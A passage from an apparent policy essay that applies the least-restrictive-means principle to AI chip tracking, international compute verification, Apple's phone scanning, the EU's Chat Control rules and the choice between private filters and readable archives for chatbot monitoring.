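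The Chip Security Act, a US bill introduced in May 2025, would use checks like this to stop people from smuggling AI chips to China. Chipmakers would have to track their most advanced processors and tell the government if they suspect that chips have reached prohibited users, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the draft allows for inspections, signed statements from companies, or location signals from the chip.

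A signed statement is the least intrusive method, but a smuggler would lie in it. An inspector can confirm that the chips are there but also sees the rest of the building. A location signal reveals little beyond a rough position and would be hard to fake as long as the chip's key stayed secret. If it works, it is arguably the least intrusive method that would catch a smuggler.

In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Nvidia is a member, yet Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's staff told him the company could do the tracking. The staff put nothing in writing, and Newsroom America reports that Nvidia didn't respond to questions about his account. Nvidia later said it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to use its location tracking, which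 makes it hard to maintain that tracking is infeasible.

Nvidia had also objected in 2025 to backdoors and remote off-switches in chips, on the grounds that hackers could use them too. This objection is serious for a flexHEG system that can stop a chip from working, but weaker for a location check, which only has to respond to a query. Still, attackers can target any software that responds to outside messages, and a later update could add an off-switch.

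The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act on 26 March 2026, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026). By November the Senate's version of the annual defence bill included it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported that in early December the last lawmaker whose consent was needed agreed to include it in the final version. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, as it has every year for half a century.

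The act by itself wouldn't be enough to verify an agreement between the two states. Washington would learn where American chips are but not what they compute, and Beijing would learn nothing about chips in the United States. The act also wouldn't cover chips that China makes for itself. Under a mutual agreement, the two states could use the same technique to make each side's inventory more complete.

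### What a rival can learn from an honest report

Even when every check works as intended, a rival may learn secrets from data disclosed only to show compliance, a problem called collateral inference. In War on the Rocks, Daley warns that a series of narrow, aggregated attestations could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments. Records of chip failures could show how reliable a country's computing is. An analyst could combine these disclosures with satellite images, job advertisements and power use, and could reanalyze old records years later with better AI.

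Daley therefore wants monitoring to have "filterability". Monitors should be able to separate evidence of compliance from secret information, and the inspected state should be able to check what they collected, kept and disclosed, rather than rely on a promise to ignore the secrets. He accepts that nobody knows whether this is possible against a nation-state.

The agreement is meant to reveal some information to State B. If State A declares runs of 3, 6 and 12 × 10²⁴ FLOP over three quarters, State B can see that State A is doubling its compute with each run. Both sides agreed to give this warning, even if State A would rather keep the increase quiet. The agreement isn't meant to reveal how State A connects its chips or how often its runs fail, because State B can confirm the declarations without knowing either.

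Cankaya's design meets part of Daley's requirement, since State A gets a copy of everything that leaves the building. But State B could still count the fingerprints. If it received 10 million on a normal day and 30 million on the day of a product launch, it would learn how busy the data centre was without reading the traffic. State A could hide this by filling quiet periods with dummy traffic, but it would then have to keep records of that too.

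The danger depends largely on how much each report contains. Suppose a facility answers only yes or no once a month for each of 50 data centres. State B then receives at most 600 bits a year, and if every answer is yes, it learns almost nothing beyond that. Hourly figures for every cluster would reveal much more. Daley doesn't estimate how much an analyst could learn from either kind of report. His argument is therefore a good reason to keep reports short and infrequent, but not to assume that they can't be safe. The states could test the risk by giving a team of analysts a year of practice reports and asking it to reconstruct a laboratory's schedule.

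A yes-or-no report once a year would protect State A's secrets very well, but it could come too late to warn State B, because the 100 missing chips in the earlier example need only 116 days. State B would want answers at least every few months, and sooner if it suspected something.

Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, is more optimistic than Daley. He points out that people can check code line by line to ensure it reveals only the agreed result, whereas nobody can make an inspector forget what he saw. He also says that states could apply the method from the 2024 trial by OpenMined, Anthropic and Britain's AI institute at scale today. That seems too optimistic even for commercial models, since the trial was a rehearsal with public material. For state secrets, Harack himself warns against relying on current confidential computing, because it wasn't designed to withstand the great powers. His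 answer to Daley is stronger on what happens inside the secure computing environment than on what an analyst can work out from the results.

Shih, Song and colleagues are more cautious in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (November 2026). They describe three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure, which they think could widen the scope for cooperation on cross-border risks. They say the methods differ in maturity, and that finding arrangements both countries can accept will take more research, testing and work with public authorities and industry. The two governments could begin with a declared run on a model that neither considers sensitive, and test the methods by letting each side try to cheat.

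## Can privacy-preserving tools widen surveillance or weaken oversight?

The tools described so far all show an overseer less than a full inspection would, so the least-restrictive-means rule seems to favor them. Some security researchers object that a tool that reveals little about each person makes it acceptable to watch millions of people whom nobody watched before. Some scholars of regulation object that companies can use the same kinds of tools to hide their own conduct from the authorities.

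### Apple's plan to scan phones

The best-known dispute about wider surveillance concerns client-side scanning, in which software on a person's own device checks content before encryption or after decryption. Apple proposed such a system in *Expanded Protections for Children* (August 2021). The system would have checked photos bound for iCloud, Apple's online storage service, for known images of child sexual abuse.

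The system relied on perceptual hashes. Unlike an ordinary hash, a perceptual hash gives similar pictures the same fingerprint, so it still recognises a photo that someone has resized. Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (2021), in *Bugs in our Pockets*, describe roughly this procedure:

1. Child-safety organisations supply fingerprints of known abuse images. Apple uses only those that organisations in at least two jurisdictions have supplied.
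2. The list reaches each phone, in encrypted form, with a normal software update.
3. The phone compares each photo bound for iCloud with the list. The encryption hides the result from the phone itself.
4. Apple's servers learn nothing until an account has about thirty matches. They then receive low-resolution copies of the matching photos.
5. The servers check those copies with a second, secret hash function, and an Apple employee looks at them before Apple reports anyone.

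This was much less intrusive than searching everyone's photos on a server, judged by what Apple would see. Apple would have learned nothing about a user with no matches, or even with twenty.

Outsiders soon found weaknesses. They recovered the hash function from an existing version of the iPhone's software, and within 48 hours of the function's publication someone had made harmless-looking images with the same fingerprints as other pictures. Apple delayed the launch and later dropped the plan. *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate* (Tsai, 2025) links to Tsai's December 2022 post about that decision.

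### The case against scanning everyone's device

Abelson and his thirteen co-authors, all security specialists, call client-side scanning "bulk intercept, albeit automated and distributed." They object to scanning on people's own devices as well as to the number of people it covers. A server can scan only what people upload, but a scanner on a phone could also search notes and photos that the phone's owner never meant to send. Apple's policy was to scan only photos bound for iCloud, but a software update could have removed that limit.

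Critics' best argument against phone scanning is that it removes the protection that cost provides. An American wiretap cost $119,000 on average in 2020, and police must treat it as nearly a last resort. At that price, tapping a million people would cost $119 billion, so the expense protects most people even if the law fails to. But once every phone has a scanner, searching one more phone costs almost nothing.

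They also doubt that scanning would catch the right people. In one study they cite, researchers could get 99.9% of the images past the scanner with changes a person would hardly notice. A careful criminal could do the same, while everyone else's phone would still be scanned.

The comparison with wiretapping goes too far in one respect, because a police officer on a wiretap hears what people say, while nobody at Apple would have seen anything from most users. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that compiles lists of abuse images, says that matching known images is effective and preserves privacy. This reply doesn't address the cost argument, which is about what a government could do with the scanner later.

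Whether scanning on the phone reduces exposure also depends on what would happen without it. It exposes less than having Apple search the same photos on its servers, but more than not searching them at all. Abelson and colleagues count any system meant as a private space as a client, wherever the hardware is, so their argument also applies to filters inside private AI services. The argument is much weaker against a filter that only refuses requests and doesn't report anyone.

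### The EU proposal on scanning messages

In May 2022 the European Commission proposed letting authorities order messaging services to search for child abuse material, including in end-to-end encrypted chats. Its draft required "the least intrusive technologies available", according to Mondaq's *Chat Control*. The European Parliament rejected client-side scanning, and so did the member states after years of talks, as the German news site netzpolitik.org reported in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*.

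Meanwhile, temporary rules that had allowed companies to scan messages voluntarily lapsed on 3 April 2026. Europol, the EU's police agency, had feared that investigations would slow down sharply without them, according to Agence Europe's *Europol fears a sharp slowdown in investigations into online child sexual abuse*. In July, members of Parliament voted 314 to 276 to reject a revival of the rules, but rejection needed 360 votes (Kosmo's *Datenschutz vs. Kinderschutz*).

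The revived rules, set out in the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (2026), run until 3 April 2028. They exclude any message "to which end-to-end encryption is, has been or will be applied." The lapsed rules had allowed scanning a message on the phone before encryption, but the words "will be" now rule this out, as Bluewin's *EU Reaches Consensus on "Chat Monitoring"* explains.

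Negotiators are still arguing about permanent rules. At least nine governments want companies to be allowed to search for known and new images and for grooming, meaning adults' attempts to approach children for sexual abuse. Parliament wants to allow searches only for known images, only of specific users, and only with prior approval. By the end of November 2026, negotiators had provisionally excluded encrypted messages, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026).

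A proposal by the Irish Council presidency, leaked on 1 December, would remove the explicit protection for encrypted messages. The German Bar Association warns that this could allow client-side scanning again, as netzpolitik.org reports in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*. The negotiators planned to finish on 8 December. More than 600 scientists asked them to choose Parliament's approach, arguing that nobody can yet detect new images or grooming with an error rate below a few percent (TechRadar's *Chat Control*).

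Both the 2022 draft and the current temporary rules apply a version of the least-restrictive-means rule to the scanning technology, so a company can choose the least intrusive scanner available and still scan everyone. Parliament in effect also applies the rule to the number of people searched. That is the better reading, because how restrictive a measure is depends partly on how many people it covers. The temporary rules describe voluntary scanning as an interference with the rights of all users, not only those it flags.

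In a similar example, India's rules require large messaging services to be able to trace the first sender of a message, but forbid tracing orders if less intrusive means would work. The restriction applies to each order, but the company has to build the tracing system for all its users beforehand.

### Giving an old filter new targets

Function creep, the later use of a monitoring tool for purposes beyond the one that justified it, is especially easy with a filter. A filter compares content with a list, so whoever controls the list decides what gets flagged. Suppose a government secretly adds two hundred fingerprints of protest photos to a list of a million fingerprints of abuse images. The app would look the same and run at the same speed, and even someone whose photo matched might not find out.

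Verification alone doesn't solve this. An attestation can't be used to check a list that the measurement leaves out, and if the measurement includes the list, adding a new target looks like any routine update. MacRumors' *Apple Outlines Security and Privacy of CSAM Detection System in New Document* (2021) reported that Apple planned to publish a fingerprint of its whole list with each version of its software. Users could then have confirmed that they had the same list as everyone else, but not what was on it.

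Examining the images behind the list would not always help either. Abelson and colleagues describe how an attacker could alter a real abuse image until it shared a fingerprint with a protest photo. A curator would see illegal material and approve it for the list, and the filter would then flag both images. Machine-learning filters are even harder to inspect because their targets are spread across millions of numbers instead of written in a list.

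Apple replied that its reviewers would confirm a flagged photo only if it showed child abuse, so adding a protest photo to the list would have no effect unless someone also coerced the reviewers (9to5Mac). This review is a real obstacle to secretly changing the list, but a government able to coerce Apple over the list might be able to coerce it over the reviewers too. Abelson and colleagues note that Apple has given in to government pressure before, for example by removing an opposition voting app from its Russian store. Two governments could also collude to get around the rule about separate jurisdictions.

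Other safeguards each stop some kinds of function creep:

| Safeguard | What it can prevent | What it can't prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Published target list | New targets that nobody outside knows about | New targets that a government adds openly |
| Published fingerprint of a secret list | A special list for one person or country, if devices check the fingerprint | A new target for everyone, hidden among the real ones |
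| Narrow legal purpose | Lawful use of the tool for anything else | Secret misuse, or a later law with a wider purpose |
| Public log of each change | Secret or backdated versions | The change itself |

Publishing the list is the simplest of these, but companies can't publish abuse images, and a detailed list of dangerous laboratory techniques would help the people it was meant to stop. A chatbot company could publish its general categories and let an auditor read the rest.

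A log would be more useful if each entry recorded who requested the change and how the new filter performed on harmless material. An auditor might run 10,000 ordinary political conversations through every version. If the old filter flagged 3 and the new one flagged 240, the company would have to explain why. This test would catch a broad new target, but probably not a filter aimed at one person or one photo.

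China's Green Dam shows why such tests matter. From 2009 the government required the program on all new personal computers sold in the country. It presented Green Dam as a pornography filter, but the program also looked for phrases such as "Falun Gong", the name of a banned spiritual movement, and reported them to the authorities. Someone who tested it with religious texts could have discovered this.

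The European rules show that a tool's scope can also shrink. They limit scanning to a "sole purpose", require companies to publish yearly figures on cases and errors, and end on a fixed date. Because the old rules had expired, governments that wanted scanning back had to accept Parliament's exclusion of encrypted messages. An expiry date gives opponents a regular chance to narrow a tool's scope, but the Irish proposal shows that supporters can use the next round of negotiations to widen it again.

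### Keeping regulators out

Yew and Judge (2025) make the opposite complaint in *Anti-Regulatory AI*. They argue that companies can use privacy tools to move their data into a form that existing rules arguably don't cover. Their argument builds on the legal scholar Tim Wu's account of how programmers can use code to reduce the law's burden on them. Wu's main example was file-sharing software, whose developers tried to avoid copyright law through its design.

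In 2018, Google and Mastercard agreed to compare encrypted data about online advertising and purchases in shops. They used private set intersection, which lets two parties find the entries their lists have in common without revealing the rest. Google could learn whether an advertisement had led to a sale. It said the encryption prevented both companies from seeing each other's personally identifiable information. A company can argue on that basis that privacy law doesn't apply.

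This deal supports both objections. The tool exposed less than an exchange of raw records would have, but without it, the companies might have considered any exchange too risky. If so, the realistic alternative was no exchange, and the tool increased what companies could learn from people's purchases.

Federated learning raises a different problem. Each user's phone trains a copy of a model on its own data and sends back only the changes to the model, so the company never collects the data. In 2021 Google told EU lawmakers that such techniques would make it hard to show compliance with the draft AI Act's rules on datasets, or to give regulators direct access to the datasets. It asked the EU to prioritize the privacy tools.

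Yew and Judge describe synthetic data, which a computer generates to imitate real records, as a third route. A company can argue that it needs nobody's consent because it generated the data instead of collecting it, and no real person appears in it. They also cite work on how developers could use federated learning to get around thresholds based on compute. A rule that counts only the compute in one data centre might miss a training run spread over many devices.

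The evidence shows a motive and an opportunity for evasion more clearly than it shows successful evasion. Google's submission is the strongest example because the company itself said the tool would conflict with the rule. But the final Act contains no explicit exemption for privacy tools, and Google may have been describing only an engineering problem. Yew and Judge don't claim that the tools fail to protect people. For example, a messaging company that encrypts its users' chats may protect those users from hackers and also save itself the cost of answering subpoenas.

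### Building the check into the tool

Google's objection assumed that a regulator would need the dataset itself, but often she only needs the answer to a question about it. Suppose she suspects that a voice assistant works badly for older people because its developer trained it on too few of their recordings. She could write a short program that counts recordings by age group on each phone, and let the phones return a noisy total. If 2% of the recordings came from people over 70, she would have her evidence without listening to any recordings.

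Commitments and secret tests like the one Google and AVERI ran offer similar possibilities. Two companies that compare encrypted lists could also log each comparison and its purpose, and a regulator could inspect the log without seeing any customer's name.

Someone has to ask for these features before the company builds the system. If a service deletes its conversations every night and keeps no cryptographic commitments to them, a later law can't recover the evidence. The EU's scanning rules are a useful precedent because a company must normally assess the privacy risks of a scanning technology and consult the data protection authority before using it. A regulator could use the same consultation to agree on the questions the tool must be able to answer.

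A vague promise of outside verification isn't enough. Apple suggested that a third party could check its target list, but Abelson and colleagues note that Apple hadn't named one and had specified the check poorly. The company also has an interest in keeping the permitted questions narrow.

Even good built-in checks work best for questions that a regulator can state in advance, such as whether a filter ran or which age groups are in a dataset. They are much worse at revealing problems nobody has thought of, which an inspector might notice by reading through ordinary files. A regulator therefore still needs other sources of information, such as interviews with staff or, when there is a specific reason, access to individual records.

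### How to add up intrusion

The least-restrictive-means rule requires ranking measures by burden, but the burden falls on many people in different amounts. The European dispute is about how to distribute it. *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase* (Meister, 2026) describes a choice between allowing services to scan all their users and requiring them to scan suspects. Targeted scanning exposes fewer people than general scanning, but it exposes each of them much more.

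In a hypothetical service with 10 million users, each person's exposure is scored from 0 (nothing) to 100 (someone reads everything). Under the general scan, software checks everyone's messages, and employees read a few flagged messages from 1,000 people. An automatic check that finds nothing scores 0.01, and a review by an employee scores 10. Under the targeted search, officers with a judge's approval read all the messages of 500 suspects.

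| | General scan | Targeted search |
|---|---|---|
| Slight exposure | 9,999,000 people at 0.01 | Nobody |
| Greater exposure | 1,000 people at 10 | 500 people at 100 |
| Sum | About 110,000 | 50,000 |
| Worst-off person | 10 | 100 |

If bᵢ is the exposure of person i, the burden B(m) could mean the total exposure, Σbᵢ, or the exposure of the worst-off person, max bᵢ. The targeted search is less than half as intrusive by the first measure but ten times more intrusive by the second, so people who agree on all the facts can still reach opposite conclusions.

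The sum also depends heavily on the score for an automatic check that finds nothing. If that score falls from 0.01 to below 0.004, the general scan has the smaller sum as well. Supporters of scanning would put the score near zero because no human sees the messages, while opponents would put it higher because people who know software checks their messages may write differently. No experiment could settle the exact score, but surveys could show how many people change what they write.

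Both counts leave out the risk of misuse. Suppose there is a 1% chance that someone gives the general scan political targets and exposes all 10 million users at a score of 5. That adds an expected exposure of 0.01 × 10,000,000 × 5 = 500,000, more than four times the exposure from normal use. A targeted system can have a built-in limit, like the wiretap equipment in mobile networks, which Abelson and colleagues mention supports only a limited number of taps. With a limit of 500 people, the same 1% chance of complete misuse would add 500.

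Suspicion should matter too, because a judge has seen some reason to search each of the 500 suspects, while the 10 million users have given nobody a reason to search them. If 400 of the suspects turned out to be guilty and we counted only innocent people's exposure, the targeted search would score 10,000 and the general scan would still score about 110,000. But each of the 100 innocent suspects would have lost far more privacy than anyone under the general scan, so comparing only the totals would be unfair to them.

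A cautious approach is to call one measure less intrusive only if it intrudes less both in total and on the person most affected, counting the risk of misuse. When these two tests disagree, whoever chooses should say which one they relied on and why. The comparison also assumes that both measures work equally well, which is doubtful here because a targeted search can find only people someone already suspects.

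### When the objections succeed

A privacy-preserving tool is not the less intrusive choice if it monitors people or private spaces that nobody would otherwise have monitored and a narrower search would work just as well. A scanner on every phone is open to this objection, but a filter that replaces a chatbot company's readable archive usually isn't, because the company could already read the same conversations.

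A tool that replaces something worse can still lose its advantage if its operator can secretly change what it targets. This objection is strongest when outsiders can't inspect or test the new targets and nothing limits how many people a change would expose. It applies much less to a filter with published categories, independent tests of every version and no power to report anyone.

A privacy-preserving tool can also fail the least-restrictive-means test by weakening oversight. A service that deletes everything may well be the least intrusive option for its users, but it fails the equal-effectiveness condition if a regulator needs evidence that it can't provide without the deleted records. The rule then doesn't require anyone to prefer it. The company can answer this objection by showing that its tool gives the regulator the same answer without the records. If it can't, it should at least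 have to explain why it built the tool to delete them.

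## What if the less intrusive measure works less well?

A private filter will rarely catch exactly as many attackers as a readable archive. If it catches nearly as many, the outcome depends on how one reads the least-restrictive-means rule. On the strict reading, the equal-effectiveness condition excludes the filter if it misses even one attacker the archive would catch. On the marginal reading, the archive's extra safety has to be worth its extra intrusion.

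Philosophers of war face the same problem. Hurka (2008), in *Proportionality and Necessity*, points out that the duty to fight only as a last resort would be easy to apply if some alternative achieved everything a war would. But diplomacy often achieves only part of what a war would.

### Winning by defining the aim

On the strict reading in Barak's *Necessity* (2012), a law is unnecessary only if a less harmful one would advance its purpose equally. One of his examples is a German ban on certain rice sweets containing cocoa powder, meant to stop shoppers from buying them by mistake. The Constitutional Court struck down the ban, reasoning that a warning label would work as well. But some shoppers don't read labels, so the ban presumably protected a few more people. Even this textbook case seems to allow a small loss of effectiveness.

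A government can avoid that kind of ruling by describing its aim so precisely that only its own measure achieves it. This happened in the Supreme Court of Canada's *Alberta v. Hutterian Brethren of Wilson Colony* (2009). The Hutterites, a Christian community, believe the Second Commandment forbids them to be photographed. For almost thirty years Alberta let them drive on licences without photos, and nobody produced evidence of harm. In 2003 the province ended the exemption to prevent identity theft. The Hutterites offered to carry licences marked as not valid for identification.

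The majority described the purpose of the photo requirement as having "a complete digital data bank of facial photos". The Asper Centre's *Alberta v. Hutterian Brethren of Wilson Colony* explains that this definition left no less restrictive alternative. The province won four to three. A lower-court judge had thought the extra protection "very slight", and her court noted that many Albertans have no licence.

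The province had a real argument, since its facial recognition software couldn't stop an impostor from renewing a licence that had no photo on file. But that argument is about how much a few hundred exemptions would reduce security, and the amount no longer matters once the aim is a *complete* data bank.

A regulator could likewise choose an aim for chatbots that rules out less intrusive measures. Only an archive can provide "a complete record of conversations for later investigations", but a filter might be enough for "keeping people from getting help with biological weapons". Courts can insist that governments state aims without naming the means, but an aim such as "stopping at least 95% of attempts" would still rule out a filter that stops 90%.

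### Making the extra safety justify the extra intrusion

The most careful case for the marginal reading comes from the ethics of self-defence. Lazar (2012), in *Necessity in Self-Defense and War*, imagines a defender who can shoot an attacker dead or disarm her, breaking a rib. Shooting has a 0.9 chance of saving his life, and disarming her 0.85. On the strict reading he may kill her, because no gentler option works as well. Lazar finds it implausible that an extra 0.05 chance of survival could always justify a death.

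He considers letting the defender choose only among options with a "similar" chance of success. Someone then has to decide how close counts as similar, and the same objection applies at that cutoff. Kass's softer wording for public health, which allows any loss of effectiveness that isn't significant, has the same weakness. Ignoring effectiveness would be worse, since the defender would have to try disarming her even if that had only a 0.1 chance of working.

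Lazar concludes that we have to compare the options in pairs and ask whether the additional risk averted justifies the additional harm risked. Suppose one option inflicts 10 units of harm and averts 10, while another inflicts 15 and averts 14. The second inflicts five more units to avert four more, so it is unnecessary even though it is more effective.

In the notation used earlier, let v be the value of one more unit of effectiveness, measured in the same units as the burden. A measure m then fails if there is a less burdensome alternative m′ for which

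v × [E(m) − E(m′)] < B(m) − B(m′).

If the two measures work equally well, the left side is zero and any extra burden is too much, as on the strict reading. Lazar doesn't offer a formula and doubts that any fixed threshold or order of priority could settle these trade-offs.

He also gives more weight to harming bystanders than to harming the attacker, and suggests that a defender should accept some additional risk to spare bystanders. Nearly all chatbot users are bystanders in this sense. The comparison isn't exact, because a biological attack could kill those users too, so monitoring also protects the people it intrudes on.

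### Courts that already do this

Israel's Supreme Court applied a version of the marginal reading to the barrier Israel was building in the West Bank. The case concerned about 40 kilometres of it, affecting 35,000 residents and cutting many farmers off from their fields. According to vLex's *Beit Sourik Village Council v Israel*, the court found no other route that met the army's security needs to a similar extent with less injury. The orders therefore passed the least-injury test, but most of them still failed.

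They failed at the last step, where judges weigh benefit against harm. The Supreme Court of Israel's *Beit Sourik Village Council v. Government of Israel* (2004) explains that judges can do this "in a relative manner", by comparing a measure with an alternative whose benefit is somewhat smaller. The measure is disproportionate if giving up a little of the benefit would greatly reduce the harm. Lazar makes this comparison part of the necessity test, while the court makes it afterwards, but either way a government's measure can fail because of an alternative that works slightly less well.

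The European Court of Human Rights is less systematic. Strasbourg Observers (2013) reported that it rarely applied necessity as a separate test and usually treated the existence of a less intrusive measure as one factor in the balance. A slightly less effective alternative can therefore count against a government, though even an equally effective one doesn't automatically decide the case against it. In Strasbourg Observers (2015), Eva Brems and Laurens Lavrysen described an emerging practice of placing less restrictive means at the centre of the analysis. Lavrysen (2018) still wrote in *On sledgehammers and nutcrackers* that the court had done so only occasionally.

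Even EU data protection law contains two versions of the test. A company relying on its "legitimate interests" to process personal data has to consider *less* intrusive means, while the duty to minimise data requires the *least* intrusive means, according to LSTS's *New publication by Paul De Hert and Anja Dekhuijzen*.

Critics of the marginal reading object that it gives judges too much power. *The Benefits and Dangers of Proportionality Review in Israel's High Court* calls Israel's final test the upper limit of judicial activism in constitutional law anywhere, because the court can make a state give up some of a legitimate goal. The test can also divide judges. Barak (2012), in *Proportionality stricto sensu (balancing)*, describes a case about a blanket restriction that had replaced individual checks on the entry of Israelis' spouses from the occupied territories. Five of the eleven justices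 thought the added security justified the added harm, five thought it didn't, and the eleventh thought the law had already failed the necessity test.

Weighing safety against intrusion could also protect people less in practice. *Necessity or Balancing* reports an experiment in which asking whether less restrictive means existed led to policy decisions that protected rights more than balancing did. People may find it easier to reject a pointless intrusion than to decide how much safety to give up to avoid a useful one. That is a good reason to ask first whether a less intrusive measure would work as well, and only then whether the extra safety justifies the extra intrusion, as Israel's court did.

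### Ten more attempts a year

Suppose a service has 100 million users, who make 200 serious attempts a year to get help with a weapon. Full monitoring, with a readable archive, stops 95% of them, and a private filter stops 90%.

| | Private filter | Full monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts stopped | 180 | 190 |
| Attempts missed | 20 | 10 |
| Conversations staff can read | Flagged passages | Everyone's |

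Full monitoring passes immediately on the strict reading, but on the marginal reading someone has to justify exposing about ten million users for each additional attempt it stops.

That depends first on what the ten attempts would have led to. If one in a hundred would have ended in an attack, full monitoring prevents one more attack every ten years. This saves an average of five lives a year if each attack would kill 50 people, and 10,000 if each would kill 100,000. A person could reasonably reject the archive in the first case and accept it in the second. A threat to human survival would make the comparison much harder.

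The archive's benefit is also limited to the attacks it prevents. If six of the ten people would have turned to a model they could download and run at home, the archive stops four attempts and delays six. Screening DNA orders might catch some of the ten later. A filter combined with better screening could then work as well as the archive, which would satisfy even the strict reading.

Intermediate designs also matter. Suppose a filter that can also search 30 days of encrypted conversations stops 187 attempts. Lazar's method compares the archive with every less harmful option, so a supporter of the archive now has to justify it by the three extra attempts it stops instead of ten. The strict reading ignores this design because it stops fewer attempts than the archive's 190.

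All these figures are invented, and real ones would be hard to get. Suppose testers stage 200 attempts against each system, and the archive catches 190 while the filter catches 180. The observed gap is five percentage points, but with so few attempts the 95% confidence interval runs from about zero to ten. Each year, the archive might stop no more real attempts than the filter, or about twenty more. With 2,000 staged attempts against each system, that range would narrow to between seven and thirteen more real attempts stopped a year.

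More tests can't correct for tricks the testers didn't think of. Real attackers might split their requests in ways that defeat the filter but not the archive. The archive could then stop 80% of attempts and the filter 40%, a gap of 80 attempts out of 200. Or attackers might evade both equally well, and there would be no gap. The total is also uncertain, because unnoticed attempts aren't counted. A company that stopped 180 attempts can't tell from that number whether there were 200 or 360.

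### Three inspections or seven

Even with perfect measurements, someone would still have to decide how many missed attempts to accept. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were trying to agree on a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs couldn't always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so Washington wanted to inspect suspicious sites, but Moscow regarded inspectors as potential spies. Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and Washington asked for seven. In War on the Rocks, Daley stresses that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept, and that neither came from a technical expert.

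The bargaining supports him. The United States suggested 20 inspections in 1960, according to Time's *World Test Ban Chronology*, and later came down to ten and then seven. In April 1963 it was believed to have joined Britain in offering 30 over seven years, or slightly more than four a year, according to a press report in Papers Past, *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*. Kennedy administration officials disagreed about how many they needed, according to the U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. Better seismology explains part of the fall. The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban* argued that recent advances made the American demand look unwarranted, although the government maintained that tests below five kilotons could still be hidden.

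A calculation shows what an expert could and couldn't have contributed. Suppose seismographs record 70 unexplained events a year in the Soviet Union, five of which are secret tests, and inspectors pick sites at random and always recognise a test site.

| Inspections a year | Chance of catching at least one test |
|---|---|
| 3 | 20% |
| 7 | 42% |
| 20 | 82% |

An expert can fill in the right-hand column, but Kennedy and the Senate had to judge whether a 42% chance of exposure would deter Khrushchev and whether it was worth more to Washington than a treaty.

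In the end the negotiators changed their aim and left underground tests out of the treaty, which removed the need for on-site inspections (JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*). The two sides then quickly agreed to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Rival states that can't agree on how to find every hidden training run could similarly settle for a higher compute threshold, which needs less intrusive checks, and accept that they will miss the smaller runs.

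The same division of labour suits the chatbot example. Engineers can estimate that a filter will miss ten more attempts a year. People who answer to the public should decide whether ten is too many and say openly what limit they chose.

### Who has to prove it

When the evidence is weak, the result often depends on which side has the burden of proof. In the test with 200 staged attempts, the government narrowly failed to show, at the usual 5% significance level, that the filter was worse than the archive. Its critics couldn't show that the filter was as good either, so each side would lose if it had to prove its case.

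American courts put that burden on the government when they apply strict scrutiny, and Congress has extended the same test to some other cases. In *Holt v. Hobbs* (2015), a Muslim prisoner in Arkansas wanted to grow a half-inch beard. Officials feared he would hide contraband in it, or shave it off to disguise himself. Under a federal statute on prisoners' religious rights, the state had to prove that its ban was the least restrictive means, and the Supreme Court unanimously held that it had failed. Guards could search a beard as they already searched hair and clothing, and could photograph prisoners with and without beards. Most other American prison systems allowed such beards, and Arkansas gave no persuasive reason why it had to be different.

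By that reasoning, a regulator who demanded readable archives would have to explain why it wasn't enough to use systems such as OpenAI's, which search for dangerous patterns without showing staff the text.

The Supreme Court went further in *Tandon v. Newsom* (2021). During the COVID-19 pandemic, California limited gatherings in homes to three households, including gatherings for prayer. The Court voted five to four to block the limit for at-home religious exercise, because the state let more people mix in shops, hair salons and restaurants. Under the ruling, officials who allow other activities with precautions have to show that worship is more dangerous even with the same precautions. Justice Kagan dissented, arguing that California treated secular gatherings in homes the same way and that the evidence showed homes to be riskier than shops.

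If *Tandon*'s test were applied to AI, a government that let businesses use a model without readable logs but required such logs for individuals would have to show that individuals were more dangerous even with the same private filter. But both cases concerned religion, and a court hearing a Fourth Amendment challenge wouldn't have to demand as much.

South Africa's Constitutional Court also put the burden of proof on the state in *Makwanyane*, the case that ended the death penalty there. The state couldn't prove that life imprisonment would fail to achieve the same purposes (Barak). The burden mattered a great deal because deterrence is hard to measure.

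The case for deference is strongest when officials have to act before anyone can measure anything. In May 2020, when the U.S. Supreme Court refused to lift California's limits on church attendance, Chief Justice Roberts wrote that officials need wide latitude in areas of medical and scientific uncertainty. Canada's Supreme Court defers because legislatures have the main responsibility for choosing among complex schemes, so it asks whether a scheme falls within a range of reasonable alternatives (Supreme Court of Canada). Lazar's standard also helps officials under pressure, because it depends on the evidence available to the defender. Shooting an attacker is still necessary under this standard if a hidden button under the defender's desk would have raised a barrier but he couldn't have known about it.

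Israel's court limited its deference in a useful way. Security experts on the petitioners' side disputed the army's route, and the judges gave special weight to the military commander's opinion on security because he was responsible for it. But they decided for themselves whether that security was worth the harm to the villagers, which they considered a legal question (Supreme Court of Israel). A court could similarly accept an agency's estimate that a filter would miss ten more attempts and still decide for itself whether catching those ten justified an archive.

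Deference should also end as evidence becomes available. By the time of *Tandon*, a little over ten months after Roberts's opinion, officials had far more data on how the virus spread, though a change in the Court's membership probably explains more of the difference between the two rulings. Suppose a government orders archives in an emergency. It could get the benefit of the doubt for six months, on condition that an independent team tests the archive and a private filter on the same staged attempts. If the test hasn't been run by then, the government should lose that benefit. This seems fair to both sides because the government, unlike its critics, can order the test.

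### Building the alternative in time

Lazar compares only the options that are available. That makes sense for someone facing an attacker, but a government that wants an archive this year chose years earlier which research to fund. If it spent nothing on private filters, the archive may be the only measure that works, and the government would then pass the test because it neglected the alternative.

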